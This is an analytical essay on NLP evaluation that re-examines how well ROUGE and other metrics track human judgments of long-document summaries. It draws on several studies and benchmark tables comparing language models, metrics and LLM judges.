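If the scores and ratings are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.53 means that the summary with the higher ROUGE-1 score is also rated more relevant in about 68% of random pairs. A correlation of 0.29 gives 59%, and ROUGE-L's correlation on arXiv gives 54%, only slightly above the 50% expected by chance. ROUGE-1's lead over METEOR on arXiv is too small to be meaningful with 204 summaries, but its lead of 0.13 on GovReport is more convincing. Koh and colleagues concluded that researchers can keep using ROUGE to compare the relevance of long-document summaries.

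All six correlations between ROUGE scores and human ratings of factual consistency were slightly negative, and the study reports none of them as significant. ROUGE-L's correlation of −0.16 on arXiv would pass the usual significance test if the 204 summaries were independent, but they come from only 17 papers, so the test would overstate the correlation's significance. BARTScore and SummaC, which both use the source document, matched the human ratings much better.

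ROUGE agrees with human ratings even more closely when one compares system averages. Gigant and colleagues found rank correlations of about 0.9 for 12 systems, apparently using these same ratings.

### Why the test suited ROUGE

The annotators and ROUGE both compared each summary with the same reference, so neither gave credit for an important finding that the reference left out. If the annotators had asked instead whether a summary contained what a reader of the report most needed to know, some summaries would have gained credit for content that ROUGE cannot count. The correlations therefore show that shared words are a fair guide to shared ideas. They do not show how well the reference's ideas reflect what matters in the document, and many arXiv references are faulty.

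The result is not circular, because people counted ideas while ROUGE counted words, and the two counts could easily have diverged. METEOR and BERTScore did no better with the same references, even though they credit synonyms or similar meanings.

The wording of the summaries probably helped ROUGE as well. Koh and colleagues suspect that ROUGE worked because both datasets are in formal language, and they warn that it may fail on more freely worded summaries. Their figures fit this, since arXiv requires more paraphrasing than GovReport and all three ROUGE correlations are lower there. The summarisers had also learned from thousands of references in the same style. A system that has learned to write "GAO recommends that the agency" where the references do will match their words whenever it makes the same point, while a language model without that training may word the point differently.

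The correlation between ROUGE and relevance would probably have been lower for a set of ordinary summarisers with similar access to the document. Six of the 12 versions read sentences selected with the help of the reference, which gave them more of its words and ideas and so raised both ROUGE and relevance. The 12 versions also spanned about seven ROUGE-1 points on each dataset, far more than the half-point gaps that ROUGE cannot reliably order.

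These differences largely explain why the correlations on SQuALITY were close to zero. Its raters knew the story and judged overall quality, its writers worded their answers freely, and its machine summaries came from only two systems, both weak.

### More relevant, less accurate

On average, the oracle versions scored 3.6 ROUGE-1 points higher than the lead versions on arXiv and 3.2 points higher on GovReport. The annotators also found them more relevant, although the difference was not significant for BART on arXiv. But the oracle versions were often less consistent with the source. The selected sentences came from different parts of the document and did not follow on from one another, and the models more often connected them wrongly. For example, a summary might present one finding as the cause of another when the report discusses them in separate chapters.

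Pursuing a higher ROUGE score therefore improved these systems' coverage but often made them less accurate. PEGASUS with 1,000 tokens of selected sentences was an exception. It had the highest ROUGE-1 on GovReport, 63.5, and also the smallest share of summaries with an error, though that share was still 60%. Across all versions, 81% of the GovReport summaries and 35% of the arXiv summaries contained at least one factual error. The GovReport summaries were almost three times as long, which gave the models more chances to make errors.

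ROUGE-1 scores barely differed between BART and PEGASUS. Averaged over the six versions of each model, BART led by 0.4 points on arXiv and PEGASUS led by 0.4 on GovReport. However, human annotators rated PEGASUS higher on relevance on average and found fewer factual errors in its summaries in most settings. Koh and colleagues describe PEGASUS as considerably better.

ROUGE also did not reflect a difference in how the two models used longer input. For the lead versions, the researchers estimated how much relevance rose with each additional 1,000 tokens of the document. The table applies that estimate to the full increase from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens and compares it with the change in ROUGE-1.

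| Model and dataset | Gain in ROUGE-1 | Estimated gain in relevance, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| BART, arXiv | 2.8 | 19 |
| PEGASUS, arXiv | 2.7 | 2 |
| BART, GovReport | 1.8 | 21 |
| PEGASUS, GovReport | 1.4 | 14 |

On arXiv, nearly equal gains in ROUGE accompanied a large improvement in human ratings for one model and almost none for the other. The estimates are based on 17 documents, and the estimate for PEGASUS on arXiv does not differ significantly from zero, so the true difference between the models may be smaller. ROUGE and the human ratings changed in the same direction in all four cases.

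### The same ratings in a wider comparison

*LLM-ReSum* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 metrics on seven datasets with human ratings: the arXiv and GovReport ratings from 2022, SummEval, two more sets of news summaries, a set of Reddit posts, and a new collection of patent summaries. The results are more mixed than the abstract's statement that overlap metrics such as ROUGE and BLEU "exhibit weak or negative correlation with human judgments". These are the values of Kendall's tau for ROUGE on four of the datasets.

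| Dataset | Quality | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovReport | Coverage | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| GovReport | Accuracy | 0.15 | −0.06 | −0.06 |
| arXiv | Coverage | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| arXiv | Accuracy | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| SummEval | Coverage | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| SummEval | Accuracy | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| SummEval | Coherence | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Reddit posts | Coverage | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
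| Reddit posts | Coherence | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.09 |

"Negative" describes BLEU far better than ROUGE. Across all seven datasets, 11 of BLEU's 16 correlations are below zero, some far below. Only four of the 48 correlations for the three ROUGE measures are negative, and none is lower than −0.08. "Weak" fits the coherence correlations and most of the others, but not ROUGE-L's correlation of 0.55 with coverage on GovReport.

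The tau of 0.55 is a system-level figure. The values for the two long-document datasets are consistent with rankings of 12 systems, which make 66 pairs. If so, ROUGE-L put 51 pairs in the same order as the annotators and 15 in the opposite order. Against the annotators' accuracy ratings, it put 31 pairs in the same order and 35 in the opposite order. With only 12 systems, tau has to reach about 0.45 to be statistically significant, so the differences between ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L within a row are mostly noise.

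The figures are hard to reconcile with those of Gigant and colleagues, whose rank correlations for ROUGE-1 would normally correspond to a tau of about 0.7 or 0.75 rather than 0.49 and 0.39. The most likely reason is that the two studies compared the summaries with different texts. Nguyen and colleagues describe their focus as evaluation without references, and their patent collection has none, so on patents they can only have computed ROUGE against the source. If they did so throughout, it would help explain why ROUGE correlated better with accuracy than with coverage on SummEval, since ROUGE would then reward copying from the article, and copied sentences are usually true. It would also help explain why BERTScore had a tau of −0.46 with GovReport coverage, when its correlation was positive in the 2022 study, which compared summaries with references.

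ROUGE computed against the source document is a different measure from the ROUGE in published results tables, so the low values in *LLM-ReSum* are weak evidence against ordinary ROUGE, and the 0.55 is equally weak evidence in its favour.

On patents, ROUGE-1 had a tau of 0.80 with accuracy and 0.74 with coverage. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the need for exact terms in legal texts, where a synonym can change the scope of a claim. This is plausible, and one of their examples supports it: a model turned "RIBS", the name of a synchronisation method, into "bribs coordination". But the published values fit a ranking of only five systems, and neither correlation is statistically significant.

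The near-zero correlations with coherence are the clearest failure in the table, but they come from short summaries of news articles and Reddit posts. Annotators rated the arXiv and GovReport summaries only for relevance and factual consistency, so this comparison doesn't show whether ROUGE tracks the coherence of long summaries. The test with shuffled book summaries suggests that ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 do not track it.

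### Language models judging the same summaries

Nguyen and colleagues also had three fairly small language models rate the summaries after reading the source. They tested each model alone and several ways of combining the three. The table compares the tau of these ratings with that of ROUGE-L on the long documents.

| Judge | arXiv accuracy | arXiv coverage | GovReport accuracy | GovReport coverage |
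|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | −0.12 | 0.48 | 0.52 | −0.06 |
| Linkbricks, 32 billion | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.66 | −0.14 |
| Qwen2, 7 billion | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.00 | −0.31 |
| Majority vote of the three | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.39 | 0.33 | −0.06 | 0.55 |

No single measure in the table works for everything. ROUGE-L did better than every judge, and every combination of judges, on GovReport coverage. On GovReport accuracy, though, two of the three models did far better than ROUGE-L. They also did well on SummEval coherence, where the Linkbricks model reached 0.76 and ROUGE-L reached 0.12.

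Nguyen and colleagues attribute the judges' failure to the length of the reports, which they say average more than 27,000 words. That figure seems to be a count of characters. Wu, Iso and colleagues (2023) used the same 408 summaries in *Less is More for Long Document Summary Evaluation by LLMs* and counted an average of 8,553 tokens for the GovReport documents and 5,723 for the arXiv papers. The judges therefore failed on much shorter documents than Nguyen and colleagues supposed.

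Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4, a much stronger model, to rate the summaries and correlated its ratings with the annotators'. It had the same difficulty, so size alone does not seem to be the problem either.

| Rater | Relevance, arXiv | Relevance, GovReport | Consistency, arXiv | Consistency, GovReport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with the full document | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4 with selected sentences | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
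| ROUGE-1 | 0.29 | 0.53 | −0.08 | −0.12 |

GPT-4 was twice as good as ROUGE-1 at judging relevance on arXiv but far worse on GovReport. Giving it only the most useful sentences of the source helped, but it still did worse than ROUGE-1 on GovReport. The second row overstates GPT-4's performance because it shows the best of many sentence-selection methods, chosen after the researchers had seen the results. The model could take in only about 8,000 tokens, so the researchers had to truncate the longer reports.

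Part of the disagreement comes from different definitions of relevance. *LLM-ReSum* prompts the language models to rate how well a summary covers the important information in the original document, whereas the annotators had judged how many of the reference's main ideas it contained. An abstract usually states the main points that a reader would pick out of a paper, so the two definitions give similar results on arXiv. A 9,000-token audit report contains many findings that someone could call important, and only its own summary shows which of them the auditors chose. ROUGE-1 is computed against that summary, but the language models are not given it. Their low correlations on GovReport may therefore reflect a different selection of findings from the auditors' as much as a poor one.

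### Small samples of systems and documents

Older evidence on scientific papers suggests a different conclusion. Cohan and Goharian ran nine extractive summarisers on 20 biomedical articles, each with four human summaries, and scored the results with the Pyramid method. In this method, annotators mark the separate pieces of content in the human summaries and weight each piece by how many writers mentioned it. For one article, "cell mutation" appeared in all four summaries, so it counted four times as much as "TET2", a gene that only one writer named. A candidate summary's score is the total weight of the pieces it contains, divided by the highest total possible for that number of pieces.

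| Measure (F1) | Pearson's r with Pyramid score | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| ROUGE-3 (runs of three words) | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.45 | 0.28 |

Cohan and Goharian concluded that ROUGE is not very reliable for scientific summaries and proposed a replacement that uses each summary as a search query and compares the articles it retrieves. Their figures support that conclusion only for ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L, which did poorly. ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-3 did well, and ROUGE-3's Pearson correlation was slightly higher than that of any version of the replacement. The replacement did better on rank correlation, and its best version ranked the systems perfectly.

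ROUGE-1 has the lowest rank correlation here, but Koh and colleagues found that it tracked relevance better than ROUGE-2 or ROUGE-L. The type of system may explain some of this difference. An extractive summariser copies whole phrases, and with four references each copied phrase has four chances to match, so longer matches become informative. Long matches are rarer and depend more on luck when a newly worded summary is scored against one reference.

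The small sample could explain the rest. The study describes nine summarisers, but the taus in the table match a ranking of six systems with one tie, and nine systems would not normally produce them. If six were ranked with one tie, ROUGE-1 ordered eight pairs correctly and six wrongly, while ROUGE-2 ordered 11 correctly and three wrongly. A difference of only three pairs would then make ROUGE-1 look useless and ROUGE-2 look good. Cohan and Goharian advise relying on the rank correlations because the sample is so small.

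In *Legal Case Document Summarization* (2022), three law experts rated seven summarisers. Systems trained on example summaries had higher ROUGE scores than those that were not, but the experts' ratings did not show the same advantage. Lawyers may well value things in a summary that ROUGE cannot measure. But the experts read summaries of only five court cases, and a different five might have changed the ranking.

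Small samples can even change the sign of a correlation. Wu and colleagues also tested ROUGE-1 on two sets of 40 summaries with human ratings of faithfulness (factual consistency). The correlation was 0.32 on PubMed and −0.33 on SQuALITY. If the 40 summaries in each set are independent, the 95% confidence intervals are about 0.01 to 0.57 for PubMed and −0.58 to −0.02 for SQuALITY. Taken separately, the two results would suggest opposite conclusions about whether faithful summaries get higher ROUGE scores. The larger arXiv and GovReport samples give more reliable estimates, and their correlations are close to zero.

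### Long summaries by newer models

All the summarisers in the 2022 ratings were trained on the datasets' own reference summaries. People now mostly use general language models without such training, and few studies of these models' long summaries report both ROUGE scores and human ratings.

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) reports ratings for five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on texts ranging from very long Chinese fiction to European Union law. The evaluation used human raters, language models as judges, fact-checking and measures of style, but not ROUGE. On scales from 1 to 5, the human-written references scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher than the models on informativeness and faithfulness, but 0.13 to 0.25 points lower than GPT-5.4 and Claude on coherence. Because the ranking depends on which quality is rated, no single score,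 including ROUGE, could rank the summaries correctly on both content and coherence.

The models also followed the order of the source more closely than the human writers did, and used a less varied vocabulary. Both differences could change how many words a summary shares with a reference without changing how informative it is.

*LCFO* (Costa-jussà, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) provides the comparison missing elsewhere. It uses about 250 documents averaging 4,800 words from ten sources, including GovReport, SQuALITY and BookSum. Experienced writers and three language models each summarised every document at 20%, 10% and 5% of its length, or roughly 960, 480 and 240 words. For each set of summaries, three raters read the source but not the human references, and gave each summary an overall mark from 0 to 10.

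| Summary length | Writer | ROUGE-L | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | GPT-4o-mini | 33.1 | 7.25 |
| 5% | Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 38.4 | 6.27 |
| 5% | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 37.7 | 6.32 |
| 5% | People | – | 6.61 |
| 10% | GPT-4o-mini | 38.5 | 7.50 |
| 10% | Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 43.4 | 6.42 |
| 10% | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 42.9 | 6.63 |
| 10% | People | – | 7.44 |
| 20% | GPT-4o-mini | 44.5 | 7.52 |
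| 20% | Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 46.7 | 6.32 |
| 20% | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 46.9 | 6.60 |
| 20% | People | – | 7.78 |

At every length, GPT-4o-mini had the lowest ROUGE-L and the highest rating of the three models. ROUGE-L put eight of the nine pairs of models in the wrong order. The exception was the two Llama models at 20%, which were 0.2 points apart.

Most of ROUGE's failures on news summaries involve systems with nearly equal scores, but here the gaps were large. GPT-4o-mini trailed by about five ROUGE-L points at the two shorter lengths, yet raters scored it about one point higher out of ten. With about 250 documents, gaps that large are unlikely to be due to chance in which texts were chosen. The quality of the references does not fully explain the mismatch. Raters preferred GPT-4o-mini's 5% summaries to the human ones, so resembling the reference closely was not much of a merit at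 that length. But at 20% they liked the human summaries best, and the model they ranked next still resembled those summaries least.

Across all the results, Costa-jussà and colleagues report a weak positive correlation of 0.20 between ROUGE-L and the overall rating, with a p-value of 0.065. This is surprising because, within each length, ROUGE-L ranks the models in almost the reverse order of the ratings. The p-value implies about 90 data points, which matches three models, three lengths and ten sources. ROUGE-L rises steeply with summary length, and the ratings are also slightly higher at 20% than at 5%. Pooling the lengths therefore probably creates some of the positive correlation, much as pooling human and machine answers did on SQuALITY.

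The data show that readers can prefer long-document summaries with clearly lower ROUGE-L scores, at least when no system has learned the style of the references. Three models are too few to show that ROUGE-L generally ranks language models in the reverse of readers' order. The three lengths are not independent tests, since the same models summarised the same documents each time.

The conflict with the 2022 ratings arises partly because the two studies measured different things. Koh and colleagues correlated ROUGE with the share of the reference's ideas in a summary, while Costa-jussà and colleagues correlated it with an overall mark from people who had never seen the reference. Those raters also marked coverage, conciseness and readability separately, but the study compares ROUGE-L only with the overall mark. GPT-4o-mini may have included less of the content the human writers chose but been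 rated higher for readability, or it may have covered the same ideas in different words. ROUGE-L would be working as intended only in the first case.

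## Strong language models scored with ROUGE and with other measures

In the LCFO study, readers gave the highest marks to the model with the lowest ROUGE-L score, but the study covered only three models and documents of about 4,800 words. *HELMET* (Yen, Gao and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for models that can read very long inputs, scored nine models on far longer texts, using both ROUGE-L and a claim-based measure. On summaries of novels, a model with one billion parameters came within a point of GPT-4o on ROUGE-L but was 30 points behind it on the claim-based measure.

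The novels come from ∞Bench, with the names changed, and have a median length of 154,000 tokens. A second dataset, Multi-LexSum, contains legal documents from civil rights lawsuits, with a median of 90,000 tokens per case. The researchers tested the models on 100 texts from each dataset at five input limits, from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, and cut off the end of any text over the limit. The prompts specified the length of the summary.

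### A score based on claims

For the claim-based score, GPT-4o first splits the reference summary into key points, each containing one fact. It then checks which of these points the candidate summary supports, and which of the candidate's sentences the reference supports.

- recall = key points that the candidate supports ÷ all key points in the reference
- precision = candidate sentences that the reference supports ÷ all sentences in the candidate
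- score = F1 of the two × fluency

Fluency is 1 for a coherent text and 0 for an incoherent or repetitive one, so an unreadable summary scores 0 whatever it contains. Each lawsuit has a long and a short reference summary. The key points come from the short one, and GPT-4o checks precision against the long one.

One example in the judge's instructions concerns a lawsuit against the curfews that Los Angeles and San Bernardino imposed during the 2020 protests. The reference has seven key points. The candidate includes four, such as the plaintiffs' decision to drop the case, but omits the police killing that led to the protests, one of the constitutional arguments and the remedies the plaintiffs sought. Its recall is 4 ÷ 7, or 57.1. If the reference supported three of the candidate's four sentences, precision would be 75.0 and the final score 64.9. A fact counts however it is worded, as long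 as the judge recognises it.

To test the judge, Yen and colleagues took ten summaries from each dataset, written by Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B, and checked five key points in each themselves. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p − e) ÷ (1 − e),

where p is the share of decisions on which the two sides agree and e is the share on which they would agree by chance. For the novels, kappa was 0.76 for recall and 0.91 for precision. For the lawsuits, it was 0.72 and 0.83. If the summaries supported about half of the key points, a kappa of 0.76 would mean agreement on 44 of the 50 decisions. With so few decisions, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.58 to 0.94. Most of the disagreements concerned points that a summary supported only in part, where GPT-4o was more lenient than the researchers about missing details such as the names of judges.

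These results are good evidence that GPT-4o can detect whether a summary contains a given fact. They don't show that readers prefer higher-scoring summaries, because readers weren't asked which summaries they preferred.

### Nine models on the same summaries

The table gives the results at the longest input limit, 128,000 tokens.

| Model | Novels, ROUGE-L | Novels, claims | Lawsuits, ROUGE-L | Lawsuits, claims |
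|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 17.0 | 34.5 | 25.1 | 58.3 |
| GPT-4o | 17.0 | 32.9 | 23.8 | 53.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.5 | 29.2 | 19.8 | 44.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 17.7 | 19.3 | 23.6 | 43.9 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 17.3 | 15.3 | 24.7 | 38.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 16.4 | 12.1 | 23.3 | 39.7 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 16.4 | 3.1 | 22.0 | 15.1 |
| Mistral 7B, version 0.1 | 12.4 | 2.5 | 21.2 | 15.9 |
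| Mistral 7B, version 0.3 | 11.9 | 0.2 | 15.6 | 10.0 |

GPT-4o, Gemini and the four Llama models score within 1.3 points of each other on ROUGE-L for the novels, with two Llama models scoring highest. On claims, the same six models range from 3.1 to 34.5.

The two measures still agree to some extent, with a Kendall's tau of 0.50 on both datasets. But on the novels, much of this agreement comes from the two Mistral models, which rank last on both measures and account for 15 of the 36 pairs. Without them, tau falls to 0.14 on the novels and 0.33 on the lawsuits.

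Claude 3.5 Sonnet causes most of the remaining disagreement. It ranks third on claims in both datasets, but its ROUGE-L is lower than the smallest Llama model's. On a question-answering task in the same benchmark, Claude lost word-overlap points because it added conversational remarks around its answers. Such remarks may also have lowered its ROUGE-L here.

ROUGE-L did reflect one complete failure. Mistral 7B version 0.3 can't handle inputs as long as the other models can, and its ROUGE-L on the lawsuits fell from 23.2 with 32,000 tokens of input to 15.6 with 128,000. But one of its outputs, which repeated a single sentence about the study of grammar hundreds of times, still had a ROUGE-L of 12.3, almost three quarters of GPT-4o's average on the novels. Its claim-based score was 0. If ROUGE-L treats a summary as one string, the common words in each new copy of the sentence match more words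 of the reference summary in the right order.

### Reading more of the novel

The comparison of input limits is more convincing than the ranking of models, because we know in advance that a capable model should include more of the reference's content when it reads more of the book. At the median length, 8,000 tokens are about a twentieth of the novel, so a summary based on them can't include the ending.

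| Model and measure | 8,000 tokens | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, ROUGE-L | 15.9 | 16.7 | 17.0 | 17.3 | 17.0 |
| GPT-4o, claims | 13.6 | 20.7 | 26.0 | 28.9 | 32.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, ROUGE-L | 14.1 | 15.5 | 15.8 | 16.5 | 16.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, claims | 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.1 |

GPT-4o's claim-based score more than doubled, while its ROUGE-L rose by only 1.1 points and did not improve after 32,000 tokens. The small Llama 3.2 1B model gained 2.3 points on ROUGE-L, although it still covered almost none of the reference. GPT-4o with a twentieth of a novel scored slightly lower on ROUGE-L than Llama 3.2 1B with most of it.

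This test used only ROUGE-L. ROUGE-1 tracked human ratings of relevance more closely for arXiv and GovReport summaries, and it might have shown a clearer rise.

### What the wider spread is worth

The first consideration is how large the gaps between models are compared with the random variation in their average scores. A wider spread does not in itself make a measure more valid. Multiplying every ROUGE-L score by ten would spread the models over 58 points without adding any information.

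In the LongSumm re-evaluation, average ROUGE-L scores over 22 documents had a standard deviation of 0.6 to 1.6 points, which corresponds to 0.3 to 0.75 points for 100 documents. If scores on the novels vary as much, the 1.3-point gap between Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.2 1B is two to five standard errors. If we assume that claim-based scores for single summaries have a standard deviation of 15 points, their average over 100 novels has a standard error of 1.5. The 16-point gap between the same two models would then be about eleven standard errors, so the claim-based score would separate them much more reliably.

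The claim-based score does not separate the best two models. Gemini leads GPT-4o by 1.6 points on the novels, about one standard error. The two are level on ROUGE-L for the novels, and Gemini is ahead on both measures for the lawsuits. The May and August 2024 versions of GPT-4o differ by 0.4 points on the claim-based score, averaged over the two datasets.

The claim-based score can separate models consistently because of fluency rather than content, since it gives repetitive summaries a zero. A model whose summaries would average 20 on content drops to about 10 if the judge finds half of them repetitive. The published averages don't show how much of Llama 3.2 1B's low score comes from missing content and how much from zeros for fluency.

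The claim-based score does not depend on the reference's wording, but it still depends on the reference's choice of content. As with ROUGE, a true sentence about a subplot that the reference leaves out lowers precision as much as an invented one, so precision here does not measure factual consistency. Yen and colleagues also had no second human summary to score. A careful human writer might get 40 or 80, so the results don't show whether Gemini's 34.5 is poor or close to what a person would achieve.

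The benchmark also lacks a human ranking of the models, which the researchers considered too expensive. They relied instead on earlier evidence that larger models handle long inputs better than smaller ones from the same family. The claim-based score fits this expectation slightly better than ROUGE-L, because it ranks Llama 3.1 70B above the 8B version on both datasets, while ROUGE-L does so only on the novels. But if researchers accept the score because it fits this expectation, they can't also use it as independent evidence that larger models handle long inputs better.

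### The same novels with other prompts

The narrow range of ROUGE scores is partly due to the prompts. Yen and colleagues also ran ∞Bench with its original code, adapting the prompts for models that the code did not support.

| Model | ROUGE, ∞Bench set-up | ROUGE-L, new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 31.3 | 17.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 29.0 | 17.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 26.7 | 17.3 |
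| GPT-4o | 21.5 | 17.0 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 13.3 | 16.4 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 12.5 | 16.4 |

Scores in the first column span almost 19 points. The two Llama 3.2 models failed on nearly every task in this set-up, and their low ROUGE scores reflect that. The order of the other models is no more plausible than before. GPT-4o is five points behind an 8-billion-parameter model and also behind the smaller GPT-4o-mini, which scored 24.8. The new prompts specified a length, so differences in length may explain some of the wider range in the older set-up. The two columns may also use different versions of ROUGE, in which case their absolute scores can't be compared.

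In arguing against earlier evaluations, Yen and colleagues note that Llama 3.1 70B did worse overall than the 8-billion version on ∞Bench, which they consider a sign of unreliable scoring. This argument does not apply to ROUGE, because the larger model had the higher ROUGE score. It fell behind overall mainly because of a task of looking up values in a long list, where it scored 2.6 and the smaller model scored 55.0.

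### News summaries that readers preferred

*News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) reports human preferences, which are missing for the novels, but only for summaries of short texts. It compares three systems. An instruction-tuned version of GPT-3 was prompted only to summarise the article in a given number of sentences. BRIO was trained on the reference summaries of CNN/DailyMail or XSum and had the best published scores on both. T0 was trained on many tasks, including summarisation on these two datasets.

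The study used 100 CNN articles and 100 BBC articles from the spring of 2022. For each article, three people chose the best and worst summaries by their own criteria, with ties allowed. The new articles had no reference summaries, so the researchers computed ROUGE on 500 older articles from each dataset. The BBC rows of the table give ROUGE scores from XSum, which also consists of BBC articles.

| Articles | System | Best, % | Worst, % | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L |
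|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | GPT-3 | 58 | 9 | 31.9 | 24.7 |
| CNN | BRIO | 36 | 24 | 38.5 | 31.4 |
| CNN | T0 | 8 | 67 | 35.1 | 28.5 |
| BBC | GPT-3 | 57 | 15 | 28.8 | 20.6 |
| BBC | T0 | 30 | 29 | 44.2 | 35.8 |
| BBC | BRIO | 20 | 56 | 49.7 | 41.0 |

ROUGE scores match the readers' ranking on only one of the six pairs, BRIO against T0 on CNN. On XSum's BBC articles, they completely reverse the readers' order, by wide margins. Readers liked GPT-3 best even though it trailed BRIO by seven ROUGE-L points on CNN and by 20 on XSum. Before this study, a gap of five to ten ROUGE points looked like safe evidence of a real difference, but that rule came from systems that had nearly all learned from the same kind of references. It fails when only one of the systems being compared has learned to imitate those references.

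A fourth dataset, Newsroom, makes this explanation more convincing, because T0 had never trained on it. GPT-3 led T0 by 0.8 ROUGE-L points on Newsroom. On the three datasets T0 had trained on, it led GPT-3 by 3.8 points (CNN), 5.9 points (Daily Mail) and 15.2 points (XSum).

BRIO learned from unfaithful XSum references, which explains part of the result. Readers who chose its BBC summaries as the worst often mentioned misleading or incorrect information. High ROUGE scores on XSum therefore come partly from imitating the references' unfaithfulness.

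The comparison has several weaknesses. The readers' choices and the ROUGE scores covered the same models but different sets of articles. GPT-3's summaries were also longer, at about 68 words against 58 for BRIO on CNN, and some readers may have just wanted more detail. All three readers chose GPT-3 for fewer than 30% of the articles, so the preference is clear only on average. BERTScore and a measure based on answering questions from the summary also scored BRIO above GPT-3, so the problem is not limited to measures that count matching words.

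Goyal and colleagues expected the measures to fail on other kinds of text too, but they warned that readers in specialised fields might prefer a system trained on that field's own summaries. Their results don't show whether readers of government reports would, though these readers may want the standard form that such a system reproduces.

### Long texts with right and wrong answers

Shaham and colleagues had no human ratings of summaries for ZeroSCROLLS either, but their benchmark also includes long-text tasks whose answers are right or wrong, such as QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long stories and articles. The summarisation columns below give the geometric mean of ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L. SummScreenFD consists of television episode scripts.

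| Model | SummScreenFD | QMSum | SQuALITY | QuALITY, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 17.3 | 18.5 | 22.6 | 89.2 |
| Claude 1.3 | 16.1 | 14.6 | 21.0 | 84.8 |
| DaVinci003, a version of GPT-3 | 16.1 | 16.9 | 22.0 | 69.0 |
| ChatGPT | 16.1 | 15.6 | 20.4 | 66.6 |
| Flan-UL2, 20 billion parameters | 11.5 | 13.6 | 5.7 | 75.6 |

GPT-4 has the highest ROUGE score of these models on all three datasets and on GovReport. ROUGE also clearly separates the four commercial models from Flan-UL2, an open model, but it separates the commercial models from each other much less. Three of them tie on television scripts, and DaVinci003's ROUGE score matches or beats Claude's on all three datasets, even though Claude's accuracy on the QuALITY questions was 16 percentage points higher.

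The last column measures how well the models understood a story, so it does not rank them as summarisers. Flan-UL2 answered three quarters of the questions correctly but did badly when it had to write a paragraph. Length also affected the scores. Claude's answers on QMSum were longer than the references, and all the models lost points on GovReport because their summaries were short.

Doubling Claude's input from about 4,000 tokens to the usual 8,000 raised its ROUGE scores on the four summarisation datasets by between 0.3 and 1.2 points. Its accuracy on QuALITY rose by eight percentage points, and its score for putting shuffled chapter summaries back in order rose from 37.6 to 47.4. As with GPT-4o and the novels, the extra text clearly helped the model but barely raised its ROUGE scores.

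Word overlap can mislead when some models follow the requested answer format more closely than others, as a manual check of question-answering tasks shows. Answers in these tasks are given an F1 score for shared words, calculated much like ROUGE-1. On NarrativeQA, which has questions about books and films, Claude scored five points higher than GPT-4. But when Shaham and colleagues read 100 of the answers and ignored their form, GPT-4 was correct more often. The prompt had asked for a single phrase if possible. In a sample of 200 answers, Claude followed that format 191 times and GPT-4 only 71 times, usually because GPT-4 wrote full sentences. A user who needs short answers would have reason to mark GPT-4 down, but the F1 score doesn't distinguish points lost for wrong facts from points lost for extra words.

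### What remains to be measured in 2026

ROUGE's failure to separate current models matters only if their summaries differ in quality. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu and colleagues compared summaries written by people with those of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three other models. Their results suggest that quality still differs, at least between models and people. Annotators ranked all six summaries of each of 1,820 texts without knowing who had written which. They placed the human summary above a given model's in 66 to 90% of comparisons, and also rated the human summaries higher for informativeness and faithfulness.

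The researchers tested several possible explanations for this advantage. Changing the prompts and sampling settings made little difference. Because the models might have seen the references in training, the researchers also had 81 people write 120 new summaries without AI tools. With these summaries, the human lead on informativeness and faithfulness grew slightly on all five datasets.

This contradicts several studies of news summarisation and the LCFO study, in which readers preferred GPT-4o-mini's shortest summaries to the human ones. The choice of annotators may be one reason. Liu and colleagues accepted only people whose ratings of a trial set correlated closely with an expert's, and 167 of 787 candidates passed. Such a group probably cares more about content and less about smooth prose than ordinary readers do. The models were also limited to 1,024 tokens per summary, which may have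 cut some summaries short.

The gap seems to grow with the length of the source. When language models judged summaries of scientific papers, human summaries led in informativeness by 0.18 points on a five-point scale for the shortest third of the papers and by 0.54 for the longest third. Their lead in faithfulness rose from 0.26 to 0.57. A sensitive measure would therefore be most useful for long documents.

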